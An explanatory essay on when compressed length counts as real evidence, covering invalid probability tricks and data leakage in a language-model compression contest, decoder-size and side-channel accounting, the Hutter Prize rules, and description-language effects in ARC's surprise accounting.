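Another method, n-gram tilting, raised the probability of tokens that the preceding text made likely. leon2k2k2k describes an error in one version of it. One component was supposed to act only in the middle of a word, but the program determined whether the next token would continue the current word by looking at that token.

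Suppose the network gives probability 0.5 to a token that continues the word and 0.5 to one that starts a new word. The component changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. Because it switches on only when the word continues, the program scores a continuation at 0.8 but a new word at the original 0.5, and these add up to 1.3. The network's distribution and the changed one each add up to one, so a checker who tests normalisation at every position will find nothing wrong. To find the error, the checker must also test what the program would have done if the next token had been different.

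A decoder would have stopped at the first such position because it can't determine which of the two distributions the encoder used. Participants later removed the faulty components and kept a component that uses only earlier tokens, which was still in the final best model.

### Mixing predictions byte by byte

In the last days of the contest, a group of submissions reported scores between 0.90 and 1.014. They combined the network with PPM-D, an older compression method that predicts each byte from what followed the same few bytes earlier in the text. The network predicts tokens and PPM-D predicts bytes, so participants first had to split each token's probability among its bytes. If a token had n bytes and probability p, they gave each byte the probability p^(1/n). These n probabilities multiply to p, so the split doesn't change the network's own score.

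The method looked valid even to a careful reader. In *Legality clarification*, a question to the organisers, a participant judged that it satisfied three of the four conditions: causality, scoring before updating and the single pass. The participant thought the fourth, normalisation, depended on whether the condition applied to tokens or bytes, and that the method met it for bytes because both predictions were normalised over the 256 byte values.

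The network's part was not a valid probability distribution. Another participant, sharpobject, pointed this out, and leon2k2k2k's *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution* illustrates it with a vocabulary of three tokens. Two are two bytes long, start with the letter a and have probability 0.25 each, and the third is the single byte b, with probability 0.5. Under the rule, each two-byte token contributes √0.25 = 0.5 to the probability that the first byte is a, so that probability is 1. The byte b has probability 0.5, so the probabilities for the first byte sum to 1.5 instead of 1.

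The correct probability of a is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. In general, if π stands for the bytes of the current token decoded so far, the probability that the next byte is b is

p(b | π) = (total probability of tokens that begin with πb) / (total probability of tokens that begin with π)

The even split matters once PPM-D is added. leon2k2k2k works through an example from the validation text, the token " today" with its leading space. The table gives the loss on each byte, converted to bits.

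| Byte | Network, even split | Network, correct split | Even split with PPM-D | Correct split with PPM-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| space | 2.13 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| t | 2.13 | 2.19 | 2.18 | 2.24 |
| o | 2.13 | 3.45 | 2.18 | 3.37 |
| d | 2.13 | 7.13 | 2.28 | 7.22 |
| a | 2.13 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| y | 2.13 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Whole token | 12.77 | 12.77 | 7.01 | 13.02 |

The network gave the space a probability close to 1, and after "tod" it did the same for the last two letters. Nearly all the bits came from the three letters in between. The even split spreads those bits over all six bytes, so the easy bytes are assigned too many. PPM-D also gives the easy bytes high probability, so it appears to save two bits on each of them, while the hard letters keep their artificially low bit counts. With the correct split, there is nothing to save on the easy bytes, and the mixture uses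 slightly more bits than the network alone.

The same thing happened to the overall score. The network alone scored 1.08335 bits per byte, and mixing with the even split lowered this to 1.03242, an apparent gain of 0.051. With the correct split and the same PPM-D settings, the score was 1.12144, a loss of 0.038. On 151 million bytes, the apparent gain would save about 960 kB, while the actual loss adds about 720 kB. A decoding test would have exposed the error, since no decoder can divide an interval into parts that add up to one and a half times its width.

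There is some evidence that a valid mixture can help. *Non-record* (Christopher-Lee-McClendon, 2026), which independently found that the even split is invalid, reports that a properly normalised mixture with a different variant of PPM-D improves the score from 1.5430 to 1.5221. But the same network scores 1.0830 when it predicts tokens. The correct byte probabilities of a token multiply to the probability of the whole token, or slightly more if longer tokens begin with the same bytes, so splitting tokens into bytes should not raise the score at all. *Non-record* attributes the gap to bytes being harder to predict. A likelier cause is that its formula leaves out tokens that end at the byte being predicted, and so omits the actual token at its own last byte. An improvement on byte probabilities computed this way is weak evidence that PPM-D would help the original network.

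Paudel and Sheshappanavar also conclude that n-gram blending is the only technique with a clear gain among the competitive submissions. They compared the average reported scores of submissions with and without each technique, after excluding 48 scores below 0.9 that they suspected came from leaked validation data. The invalid byte mixtures had reported scores of 0.90 to 1.014, so most of them would have passed this filter and counted as evidence for blending.

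### Lowercasing and miscounted bytes

mikeapedia, in a third submission titled *Record*, reached 1.0668 by converting all text to lower case, including the validation text. That removed the need for separate tokens for "the", "The" and "THE", which had taken up 21% of the vocabulary, and improved the score by 0.0116. The byte counts were correct for all 15.4 million FineWeb documents. But they were counts of the lowercased text, and a decoder that prints "nasa" has not recovered "NASA".

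Other participants objected that this changed the text to be predicted. One of them, samacqua, said that a program could also "normalise" every character to the letter a and then predict the result perfectly. samacqua estimated that if about 2 million of the 40 million tokens contain a capital and lowercasing saves one bit on each, the score falls by 0.013, close to the whole reported gain. mikeapedia replied that a network can usually guess capitals from context, which would reduce the saving to between 0.004 and 0.010. According to leon2k2k2k, the debate ended with a ruling that lowercasing was illegal.

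mikeapedia also had a stronger argument. The contest's default tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, already alters the text. It turns ½ into 1/2 and line breaks into spaces, and it merges 4,964 Unicode characters into others. A decoding test that compared the output with the raw web pages would therefore have rejected OpenAI's own starting model along with the lowercased one. The test works only if the checker has said which version of the text counts as the original.

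romeerp (2026), in a *Record* of the same kind, found a lossless alternative. The text still goes to the model in lower case, but special tokens mark where a capital letter or a word in capitals belongs, so a decoder can restore the original. The model has to predict these tokens too, and pays for them in bits. The submission scored 1.0678, and later record models used the same tokenizer.

The extra tokens caused a separate error because some programs counted them as part of the text. One submission by anmarhindi summed the logarithms correctly but divided by 164.6 million bytes, when the original text had 151.1 million, and reported a score of 0.9796. A correction linked from romeerp's submission raises the score to 1.0672. A checker with the decoded file can get the correct byte count from the file's size.

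### Training on the test text

On April 30, several submissions scored as low as 1.043, well below the best valid result at the time, 1.0576. leon2k2k2k traces this to a default setting in a script that many participants had copied. The validation set consisted of documents 0 to 49,999, but the script started the training data at document 10,000, so the models had trained on 40,000 of the 50,000 documents used to score them. The same participant's audit of 34 related submissions, linked from romeerp's submission, found that 25 had trained on validation documents, another had reused a model from elsewhere for its evaluation, and eight were clean.

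A decoding test would not have caught this, because the probabilities were normalised and causal, and a decoder with the trained model could have restored the text exactly. The reported bits were a real code length, given the model, but they didn't measure how well the model predicts unseen text, which was the purpose of the contest.

The leak also invalidates the argument that a large saving can't be luck, because the data helped shape the code. The improvement from 1.0576 to 1.043 saved about 275 kB on the full text, while the weights could store information about the test documents in an artifact of up to 16 MB. If the description includes the artifact, the counting bound applies again. Anything the model has memorised then takes up space in the description, and training on the data becomes a permitted way to find a good two-part code.

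### How long the whole description would be

At 1.0565 bits per byte, the 151,078,222 bytes of validation text come to about 160 million bits, or a 20 MB file. Decoding that file requires the artifact, which the contest capped at 16 MB but did not count in the score. The file and a 16 MB artifact together come to about 36 MB, or 1.90 bits per byte.

Counting both parts also makes the progress look smaller. The starting model would have needed 23 MB for the text. If both artifacts fill the cap, the total fell from 39 to 36 MB, about 8%, while the contest score improved by 14%. Under a cap, a participant can improve the score by adding 100 kB of weights to save 1 kB of message, even though the total grows by 99 kB.

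A cap is reasonable in a contest for good language models, because people use a model on far more text than one test set. The rules also kept participants from bringing in outside data, since any training data that a program used during evaluation had to fit in the artifact, according to Mintlify's *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*. But the description length of one fixed data set includes the size of the decoder's model. The Hutter Prize, a contest for compressing a fixed excerpt of Wikipedia, adds the size of the decompression program to that of the compressed file.

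### When encoder and decoder round differently

A model can satisfy every condition so far and still produce a file that doesn't decode. Computers store most numbers as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A neural network adds thousands of products at each step, and different chips or software versions add them in different orders.

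In the AIXI example, the arithmetic coder gave the letter A the interval from 0 to 0.45. Suppose the decoder runs on another machine and computes the upper end as 0.4499999. If the codeword points to a number between the two values, the decoder reads a different letter instead of A. It then predicts from the wrong text, so its later intervals are wrong too and the rest of the file decodes to nonsense.

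Such gaps are narrow, but the chance of hitting one grows with the length of the text. If rounding moves each boundary by a ten-millionth of the current interval, the codeword falls into a gap at one end or the other about twice in ten million tokens. For the 40 million tokens of the Parameter Golf text, the expected number of errors is about eight, and the chance of decoding without any is about one in 3,000. The same rounding would hardly change the score.

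Ballé, Johnston and Minnen described this problem for learned image compression in *Integer Networks for Data Compression with Latent-Variable Models* (2019). In the systems they studied, the decoder runs a neural network to compute the probabilities for the arithmetic code. Many images failed to decode on a different machine from the one that encoded them. Their remedy was to run that network in integer arithmetic, where the order of additions doesn't affect the result.

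Large language models have the same weakness, even on a single type of machine. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. The main cause was that the server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Batch size varies with how busy the server is. After they rewrote the operations so that the order no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

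A scoring program already has the text, so it can process thousands of tokens at once, whereas a decoder has to recover each token before it can predict the next. The two calculations use arrays of different shapes, so their probabilities can differ in the last digits even on the same chip. To write a file that decodes, the encoder has to compute its probabilities exactly as the decoder will, which may be far slower than scoring. The best Parameter Golf models also kept training during the evaluation, so a decoder would have to reproduce every weight update to the last bit.

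## What has to be counted besides the message?

A compressed file's length can be misleading even if the file decodes perfectly, because the decoder may contain part of the data. Suppose someone writes a decoder that stores the adding network's 100 answers and prints them whenever it reads a 1. The message then takes one bit instead of 76, but the decoder contains the 332-bit table, so the two together are longer than the table alone. The trick works for any single file, including a random one. It doesn't contradict the counting bound, which applies only to codes chosen before seeing the data.

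*Better Archiver with Recursive Functionality (BARF)* (Mahoney, 2003) presents a joke compressor that reduces each of the 14 files in the Calgary corpus, a standard test set for compression, to one byte. The byte is only the file's number on a list, and the decompressor, a program of about 1 MB, contains the files themselves.

### What file names and lengths can carry

A decoder can also get information from outside a file's contents. The operating system supplies each file's name and length, and a program can count the files in a folder. An explainer can use these routes, called side channels, to pass information to the decoder without adding to the byte count. In an extreme case, an explainer could read any file as a binary number N and encode it as N empty files, which total zero bytes, if a disk could hold that many.

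When BARF can't shrink a file in any other way, it deletes the first byte and records that byte's value in the file's extension, from .x0a for 0 to .x9v for 255. Mahoney ran it three times on a file of a million random digits. The file shrank from 415,241 to 415,238 bytes, while its name gained the 12 characters ".x1b.x5z.x2l", which stand for the deleted bytes 27, 155 and 63. Mahoney points out that a properly designed test counts the decompressor and packs all the files, with their names, into a single archive, so data hidden in either place is counted.

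Mike Goldman overlooked file lengths when he offered $5,000 to anyone who could compress a random file. Entry cost $100, and contestants chose the size of the file. Toohey (2025), in *Coding challenge goes wrong*, describes how Patrick Craig took up the offer in 2001. Craig first got Goldman to accept "several compressed files" instead of one, then asked for a file of 3,145,728 bytes. He cut it into pieces at occurrences of one character and dropped that character at each cut. His 156-byte decompressor joined the pieces and put the character back. The pieces came to 3,145,528 bytes, so the whole entry, including the decompressor, was 44 bytes smaller than the original.

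Goldman refused to pay, arguing that Craig had only moved data into another part of the file system. Craig replied that the challenge "had nothing to do with compressing data" and only required him to recreate the original from a decompressor and several "compressed" files with a smaller total size. He later withdrew his claim, and Goldman kept the $100.

Under a code fixed in advance, the chance of saving 44 bytes on random data is at most 2^(−352), so the missing bits had to be somewhere. They were in the lengths of the pieces, which told the decompressor where to insert the character. Craig's byte counts imply 200 dropped characters. The number of ways to choose 200 positions out of 3,145,728 gives the information in the boundaries:

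log2 C(3,145,728, 200) ≈ 3,072 bits, or 384 bytes

Toohey reports 219 pieces, which would mean 218 cuts and about 415 bytes. On either count, the boundaries carried roughly 400 bytes of information. Adding 384 bytes for them makes Craig's entry 340 bytes longer than the original.

The boundaries carried almost twice as much information as the 200 bytes Craig removed, because he could choose where to cut. Any given character occurs about 12,288 times in a random file of this size. Recording which 200 of these places he chose takes about 1,470 bits, though the choice served no purpose. The remaining 1,600 bits encode the 200 missing bytes.

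With one file, an uncounted length can carry only about one extra bit, the same bit that the counting bound loses without the prefix condition. With 201 files, the same total can be divided in vastly more ways, so the lengths can carry much more. A checker can prevent this by accepting only a single string in a prefix code, which makes the decoder find the end of every part from the bits themselves. Craig would then have had to use bits to mark each boundary.

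### How the Hutter Prize counts

The Hutter Prize pays for compressing enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. Contestants submit a compressor and a self-extracting archive, which is a program that prints the text without any input. The score is the combined size of the two, plus the length of any command-line options they need. The programs may not read other files or use the network. Each must finish within 70,000/T hours, where T is the machine's result on a standard speed test, or about 49 hours on one core of the organisers' laptop. The programs may use 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk space, but no graphics processor. Winners must publish their source code, and the public has at least 30 days to comment before they receive any money.

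The Hutter Prize's question-and-answer page, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, justifies counting the decompressor with the same extreme case as above, a 1 GB program that prints the text from an empty archive. It also explains why the contest has a fixed time limit instead of including running time in the score. Under Levin's rule, which adds one bit for each doubling of running time, a 30-day run would add only 21 bits more than a one-second run, which is less than three bytes.

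The organisers count the compressor for a different reason. They want to reward programs that learn from the text and discourage contestants from preparing large word tables by hand. A table included in both the compressor and the decompressor counts at least twice. A compression claim about a neural network doesn't need this rule, because it makes no difference to the checker whether the explainer found the description by hand or by program.

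As of April 2026, the record in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* was 110,793,128 bytes, or 11.1% of the original. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 and received €7,950 for a 1.59% improvement. A winner must beat the record by at least 1%, so the next winning entry has to be smaller than 109,685,197 bytes.

A later entry, *cmix-obias*, builds on the record program and includes 23,002 bytes of weights that its developers trained beforehand. Under the contest's rules, these weights improve the score only if they shorten the archive by more bytes than they add to the programs.

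Even these rules leave part of the decoder uncounted, because every program also depends on the processor, the operating system and the standard libraries. *cmix-obias* relies on tables of approximate reciprocals and square roots built into the processor, and its developers supply a three-second test that checks whether another machine has the same tables. Nobody objects to leaving these parts out, because their makers did not design them with enwik9 in mind, but that reason is harder to accept when the uncounted part is a language model.

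### Large models before and after counting their weights

*Language Modeling Is Compression*, the 2023 paper with the AIXI example, reports how well language models combined with arithmetic coding compress three data sets of a billion bytes each: enwik9, grayscale patches of ImageNet photographs, and speech recordings from LibriSpeech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better. In the model names, M and B stand for millions and billions of weights.

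| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, with the weights counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Transformer 3.2M | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

If the weights aren't counted, the largest model looks best on every kind of data. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, beat PNG (58.5%) on images and FLAC (30.9%) on speech, both formats designed for such data. It could process only 2,048 bytes at a time. The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images and the speech.

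Counting the weights reverses the order. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 GB, 140 times the size of the data, and its compression rate rises to about 14,000% on all three data sets. Compressing the weights hardly helps, since gzip reduced those of a transformer with 38 million weights only to 92.2% of their size. For every 100 bytes of text, Chinchilla's output is 14.7 bytes smaller than LZMA2's, so it would have to compress about 950 GB of similar text to make up for its own size. In the experiments with smaller transformers, there was a best model size for each amount of text, beyond which additional weights took up more space than they saved.

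The text result is also weaker evidence because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so the model may have memorised parts of the text it later compressed. Memorisation is much less likely to explain its results on images and speech.

The more recent Hutter Prize record counts the decoder in full. At 11.1%, it is well below the small transformer's 17.7% and not far above Chinchilla's 8.3%, which excludes the weights. Others have continued to measure compression with pretrained models, but they do so to test the models. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) measures compression on external collections of text, and *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) uses it to test how well models generalise. Leaving out the weights is fine when comparing models as predictors, provided the text is new to all of them.

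A decoder can also use a large network without storing its weights. The encoder and decoder can start with the same untrained network and both train it on each piece of data after coding that piece, so the description needs only the training program and the encoded data. The early pieces take many bits because the network has learned little. According to the Hutter Prize organisers, large transformers have achieved the shortest codes for enwik9 this way, but they are too slow for the contest. The method gives a real description length, but it provides only a training program to someone who wants to know how the data arises.

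### When both sides already have the decoder

An explanation in English always leaves out most of its decoder. "Add the digits and keep the last digit of the sum" describes the adding network only to a reader who understands English and can add. The sentence has 49 characters, which at eight bits each take 392 bits, more than the entire lookup table. But English is predictable, and the Hutter Prize organisers cite Shannon's estimates of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. At one bit per character, the sentence takes 49 bits. Adding the 36 bits for the number of exceptions and the three exceptions brings the description to 85 bits.

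*Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding* (Achille, Ver Steeg and colleagues, 2024) compares images by how long a caption must be before it fits one image better than the other. The length of a caption h is −log p(h), where p(h) is its probability under a language model. In one example, with a limit of 36 on this length, "Italian car brand" is the best caption for two photographs together, while "Red Fiat 500 car" and "A Ferrari" are the best captions for each separately.

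This length leaves out both the language model that supplies the probabilities and whatever turns the caption back into data. In their illustrations, Achille and colleagues used LLaMA-13B, whose 13 billion weights take up 26 GB at two bytes each. If D stands for everything that the two sides share and x for the data, the full cost is

L(D) + L(x | D)

where L(x | D) is the length of the message to someone who already has D. The 85 bits for the adding network are only the second term.

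The first term can be left out without weakening the evidence if both sides fixed D without using the data. D then defines a code chosen in advance, and the counting bound holds no matter how large D is. If the explainer can choose among several decoders after seeing the data, the bits that identify the choice must be counted. Picking one of eight language models adds three bits, and fine-tuning a model on the data adds the bits needed to state every change to its weights. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features likewise counts as part of the message, because training fits it to the kind of activations it will describe.

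An early release date does not prove that a decoder is independent of the data. Chinchilla existed before anyone used it to compress enwik9, but it had been trained on Wikipedia, the source of enwik9. Similarly, a language model may have been trained on a paper about the network it is supposed to help explain. A few words could then prompt it to reproduce a memorised description, and the score would count only those words.

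One way to prevent a decoder from already containing the test data is to use data that did not exist when the decoder was made. The essay *hutter prize* criticises the contest for relying on a fixed 1 GB file, which is far too small for today's large models. It proposes testing entries on future text and giving credit only for the bits they save beyond the best existing predictions. A model can't contain text that nobody has written yet, so its size no longer has to be counted to catch this kind of cheating. For a neural network, the checker could draw new inputs after the explainer submits the description, though this helps only if the shared decoder doesn't contain a copy of the network.

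A decoder D that is independent of the data can still be large, and whether it is worth its size depends on how many messages share it. For m sets of data, the total length is L(D) plus the sum of the m message lengths, so each message's share of the decoder is L(D)/m. If a 26 GB language model saves 343 bits on each sentence like the one above, it must encode about 600 million such sentences before the savings equal its size. People use English and general language models for so many other purposes that one explanation's share of their length is negligible. But a decoder built to explain a single network has no other messages to share its length, so leaving it out makes the explanation look much shorter than it is.

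Achille and colleagues concede that their choice of language and model is arbitrary. They prove that making the decoder more powerful doesn't solve the problem. If the decoder can run its own perfect optimisation for each sample, all samples have the same structure under their definition and the distance between any two is zero, so the descriptions no longer distinguish them.

In their large benchmarks, they also replaced the probability LLaMA ordinarily assigns to a description with the average of its probabilities given each of the two items being compared. This gave better agreement with human judgments of similarity. But someone who hasn't yet decoded the items can't calculate these probabilities, so the resulting numbers aren't code lengths. A compression claim based on them would use the data to help determine the length of the data's own description.

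A shared decoder can also supply some of the information credited to the explanation, even when no one is cheating. Suppose a language model turns the English sentence into the adding network's answers. Even without the sentence, the model's predictions might favor addition, because two digits are often added. Say it gives probability 1/2 to the last digit of the sum and 1/18 to each of the other nine digits. Each of the 97 regular answers then takes one bit, and each of the three exceptions takes log2 18, or about 4.2 bits.

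| Description of the 100 answers | Bits |
|---|---|
| Lookup table, all digits equally probable | 332 |
| Language model's own guesses, no explanation | about 110 |
| English sentence and three exceptions | about 85 |

Together, the sentence and the language model save 247 bits compared with the lookup table. The model would save 222 of those without the sentence, so the sentence contributes only 25. The 247-bit saving is still good evidence that the network's answers have structure, as long as nobody fitted the model to them. To measure how much the explanation adds for a reader who already has the model, the checker has to run the same decoder with and without the explanation.

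## How much can the choice of description language change the score?

Under the invariance theorem, a result from the 1960s, changing the reference language can alter the length of the shortest description by at most a constant. The theorem applies to universal languages, in which a programmer can write an interpreter for any other language.

Let U and V be universal languages, and let K_U(x) and K_V(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs that print x in each. A translator is a string t that makes U behave like V: when U reads t followed by any V-program p, it prints whatever V would print for p. Then for every x,

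K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |t|

where |t| is the length of t in bits. To prove this, take the shortest V-program p for x. The string tp is a U-program that prints x, and it has K_V(x) + |t| bits. The shortest U-program for x may be shorter than tp but can't be longer. A translator t′ in the other direction gives the same bound with U and V exchanged. So the two lengths differ by at most the length of the longer translator, whatever x is. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, proves the theorem this way, with t as the shortest translator.

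The proof works only if U accepts the program p unchanged. A language that makes programmers write every bit twice can still express every computation, but it doubles all program lengths, and no constant bounds the increase. *Notes on random reals* (2012) therefore defines a universal machine as one that satisfies the inequality, and remarks that this definition is not equivalent to Turing's. Its example of a suitable machine uses a numbered list of all machines. A program consists of n ones, a zero, and then a program for machine n. The ones and the zero are the translator for machine n, so the translator's length is n + 1 bits and depends on the machine's position in the list.

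Changing the description language can affect a comparison between two lengths more than it affects either length alone. Suppose one network's outputs have a shorter minimal description in V than another's. In U, the first length can increase by |t| while the second decreases by |t′|, so the order is certain to stay the same only if the gap in V exceeds |t| + |t′|. The counting bound still holds in every language fixed in advance, but an explainer who saves 256 bits in one language may not save them in another.

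### A language built around one object

The theorem puts no limit on |t|. In Müller's example, s is a string of a million coin tosses and U_nice is an ordinary universal computer. Almost certainly, no short program prints s on U_nice. A second computer, U_bad, prints s when it reads the program 0. When it reads a 1 followed by y, it does what U_nice would do with y. U_bad is universal because it can run every U_nice program with one extra bit added. Yet the shortest program for s is one bit long on U_bad and about a million bits long on U_nice. A longer string would make the difference larger.

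An explainer could likewise move the adding network's stored table of answers from the decoder into the language. A checker who tries the language on other data will find only that each description is one bit longer than usual. The explainer can almost eliminate this increase by giving the table a ten-bit codeword. That codeword uses 1/1,024 of the total allowed by the Kraft inequality, so an ideal code for everything else gets only 0.0014 bits longer.

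In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter studied a more damaging case involving AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward and treats environments with shorter programs as more probable. They constructed a universal machine on which a very short program describes an environment where all rewards stop forever once the agent departs from some fixed policy, such as doing nothing. AIXI then keeps to that policy as long as it still expects a little reward from it, so it never collects the evidence that would correct its belief. A predictor that only watches a stream of data is less affected, because a bad machine adds at most |t| bits over the whole stream. That is a small share of the total for a long stream, but it can be the entire total for the adding network's 100 answers.

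### How long real translators are

Nobody uses U_bad, so we need to know how long translators between ordinary languages are. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) introduced binary lambda calculus (BLC), which is among the most compact languages for this purpose. In lambda calculus, everything is a function of one argument, and a program contains only variables, function definitions and applications of one function to another. In BLC, a definition starts with 00, an application starts with 01, and a variable is a run of ones ending in a zero. The function that returns its input unchanged is 0010.

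A BLC interpreter written in BLC is 232 bits long. A C version in the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs, takes 650 bytes without layout. Justine (2022) reduced a Linux version to a 383-byte executable. Programmers have also used BLC to write interpreters for Brainfuck, a minimal language with eight commands, and for a dialect of Lisp, a much richer language.

| Interpreter | Written in | Bits | Multiple of the 76-bit explanation |
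|---|---|---|---|
| BLC | BLC | 232 | 3 |
| Brainfuck | BLC | 893 | 12 |
| BLC | Linux machine code | 3,064 | 40 |
| BLC | C | 5,200 | 68 |
| Lisp | BLC | 163,654 | 2,153 |

These are the lengths of particular translators, and shorter ones may exist. An explainer also rarely needs a whole translator. To express the addition rule in a language without addition, for example, it only needs to define the few operations that the rule uses. But the theorem guarantees only that the score changes by no more than the length of a whole translator. Even a 232-bit change would cancel most of the adding network's saving, so the guarantee is nearly useless for explanations of this size.

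The choice of description language matters much less for large objects. A new Hutter Prize record has to be about 8.9 million bits shorter than the old one, which is over 50 times the length of the Lisp interpreter. With a margin that large, contestants would agree on who had won whether they measured in Lisp or BLC.

Even small details of notation affect the constants. Chaitin wrote his own dialects of Lisp to replace the unspecified constants in his theorems with actual numbers. One of these theorems says that the shortest program for a pair of objects is at most c bits longer than the combined length of the shortest programs for each. The value of c is 56 in the third version of *The Limits of Mathematics* and 140 in the book version. The book version gives the program that joins the two parts as `*!%*!%()`, which is eight characters, or 56 bits at seven bits per character, but counts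 it with all its parentheses written out, which makes 20 characters and 140 bits. The upper bound on the length of the shortest program for an n-bit string also rises, from 2n + 140 to 2n + 469.

More elaborate theorems have larger constants. *A New Version of Algorithmic Information Theory* shows that axioms of complexity N cannot determine more than N + 7,581 binary digits of the halting probability, which is the chance that a program made of random bits halts.

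### Recounting the bits for one circuit

ARC's surprise accounting lets us follow the effect of a code bit by bit. Its example is a circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting measures how surprising it is that this particular circuit produces those outputs, rather than the length of their shortest description, which would be "always TRUE".

The circuit has two halves, each a tree of seven AND and OR gates. Both use the same eight inputs, and some wires include a NOT. A final gate joins the halves. Each explanation's score counts both the facts it points out and whatever surprise remains afterwards.

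| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third row shows how ARC counts. Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, and the final gate's two inputs form another pair. In eight of the 15 pairs, exactly one wire has a NOT, and in the other seven, both have one or neither does. Stating this takes 15 bits. This pattern implies that corresponding signals tend to be opposites. Their correlation is −1 at the first layer and halves at each later layer, so it is −0.125 at the final gate. An OR gives FALSE only if both inputs are FALSE. The correlation lowers the probability of that from 0.25 to 0.21875, so TRUE has probability 0.78125,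 and 256 × log2(1/0.78125) is 91.17 bits.

The last row uses seven more bits to specify that each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other. By De Morgan's laws, one half is then the negation of the other, and the OR of a statement and its negation is always true.

All these numbers depend on a reference class, a probability distribution over the circuits that might have occurred. ARC's class makes AND and OR equally likely for every gate, and a NOT as likely as no NOT on every wire. Since probabilities determine code lengths, choosing a reference class amounts to choosing a code. A few other choices give these totals:

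| Change to the reference class | Explanation it affects | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equally likely gate types | All patterns | 23 | 31 |
| All 16 possible two-input gates, equally likely | All patterns | 23 | 47 |
| "One half negates the other" is one of 16 basic relations | All patterns | 23 | 5 |
| The wires of a pair differ with probability 0.6 | Pattern of NOTs | 107.17 | 107.32 |

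With four gate types, identifying a gate takes two bits instead of one, so the total is 15 + 8 × 2 = 31. If negation is one of 16 basic relations, stating it takes log2 16 = 4 bits, and the final OR takes one more bit. In the last row, the eight pairs that differ take log2(1/0.6) bits each and the other seven take log2(1/0.4) bits each, so the total for the pairs is 15.15 bits instead of 15.

That last change reverses a ranking. The explanation with the pattern of NOTs now takes 107.32 bits, which is worse than the 107.25 bits for the one that mentions only the final gate. The explanation with the NOTs is better only if the probability that two wires differ is between about 0.48 and 0.59. The explanation with all the patterns is much safer. It would lose to the single remark about the OR gate only if the language had about 8,400 or more equally likely gate types.

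ARC also proposes comparing the total with the amount of selection that went into the circuit. The designer drew the top half at random, made the bottom half its negation and joined them with an OR. A random circuit from ARC's class would meet these conditions with probability 2^(−23), so one should expect exactly 23 bits of surprise, which leaves nothing to explain. With four gate types, the probability is 2^(−31), and the explanation takes 31 bits. The explanation therefore still counts as complete, as long as both numbers come from the same reference class.

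### What became of the reference class

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, acknowledged in 2024 that the choice of AND and OR gates was somewhat arbitrary, and called this an obstacle to making surprise accounting precise. A paper on the topic was in preparation, but the central problem was unresolved. Hilton also wanted to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, or that use a reference class that doesn't correspond to any exact distribution.

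Later that year, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, examined algorithms that estimate a mathematical quantity from whatever arguments someone supplies. One example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Without any arguments, the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90, because all ten digits seem equally likely. That default plays the same role as the equally likely gates.

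The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looked for conditions that a good estimator should satisfy, such as not being able to predict its own errors. One version of this condition requires the errors to average zero over a distribution of problems, which somebody has to choose. According to ARC's *Research update*, ARC gave up this version because it ran into barriers even for small and simple sets of arguments, not because of the need to choose a distribution.

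The Alignment Research Center (ARC) returned to surprise accounting in *AlgZoo* in January 2026, with a network of ten weights that picks the smaller of two numbers and errs about once in 13,000 tries. The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs of the weights and the sizes of four of them, four for comparing coefficients, and 22 for two near-equalities that hold to one part in 2,048. Here too, each yes-or-no check takes one bit because both answers are treated as equally likely. Four of the checks are for whether a weight is larger than 1 in absolute value, and two of the weights are. If only a quarter of weights in the reference class were that large, these four checks would take 4.8 bits instead of 4. ARC considers the network fully understood because 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection during training, but ARC has not measured that amount separately.

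The same post says ARC now focuses less on this measure. ARC's main goal is to estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as random sampling would with the same amount of computation. Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, calls this a "practical intermediate target".

The choice of description language matters much less in *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as long as the network itself, up to a constant factor, so the few thousand bits needed to translate between description languages don't matter for a large network. Explanations are judged instead by the accuracy of the estimates they produce. An explanation could still simply state the answer, so ARC requires it to help with randomly chosen questions about the network.

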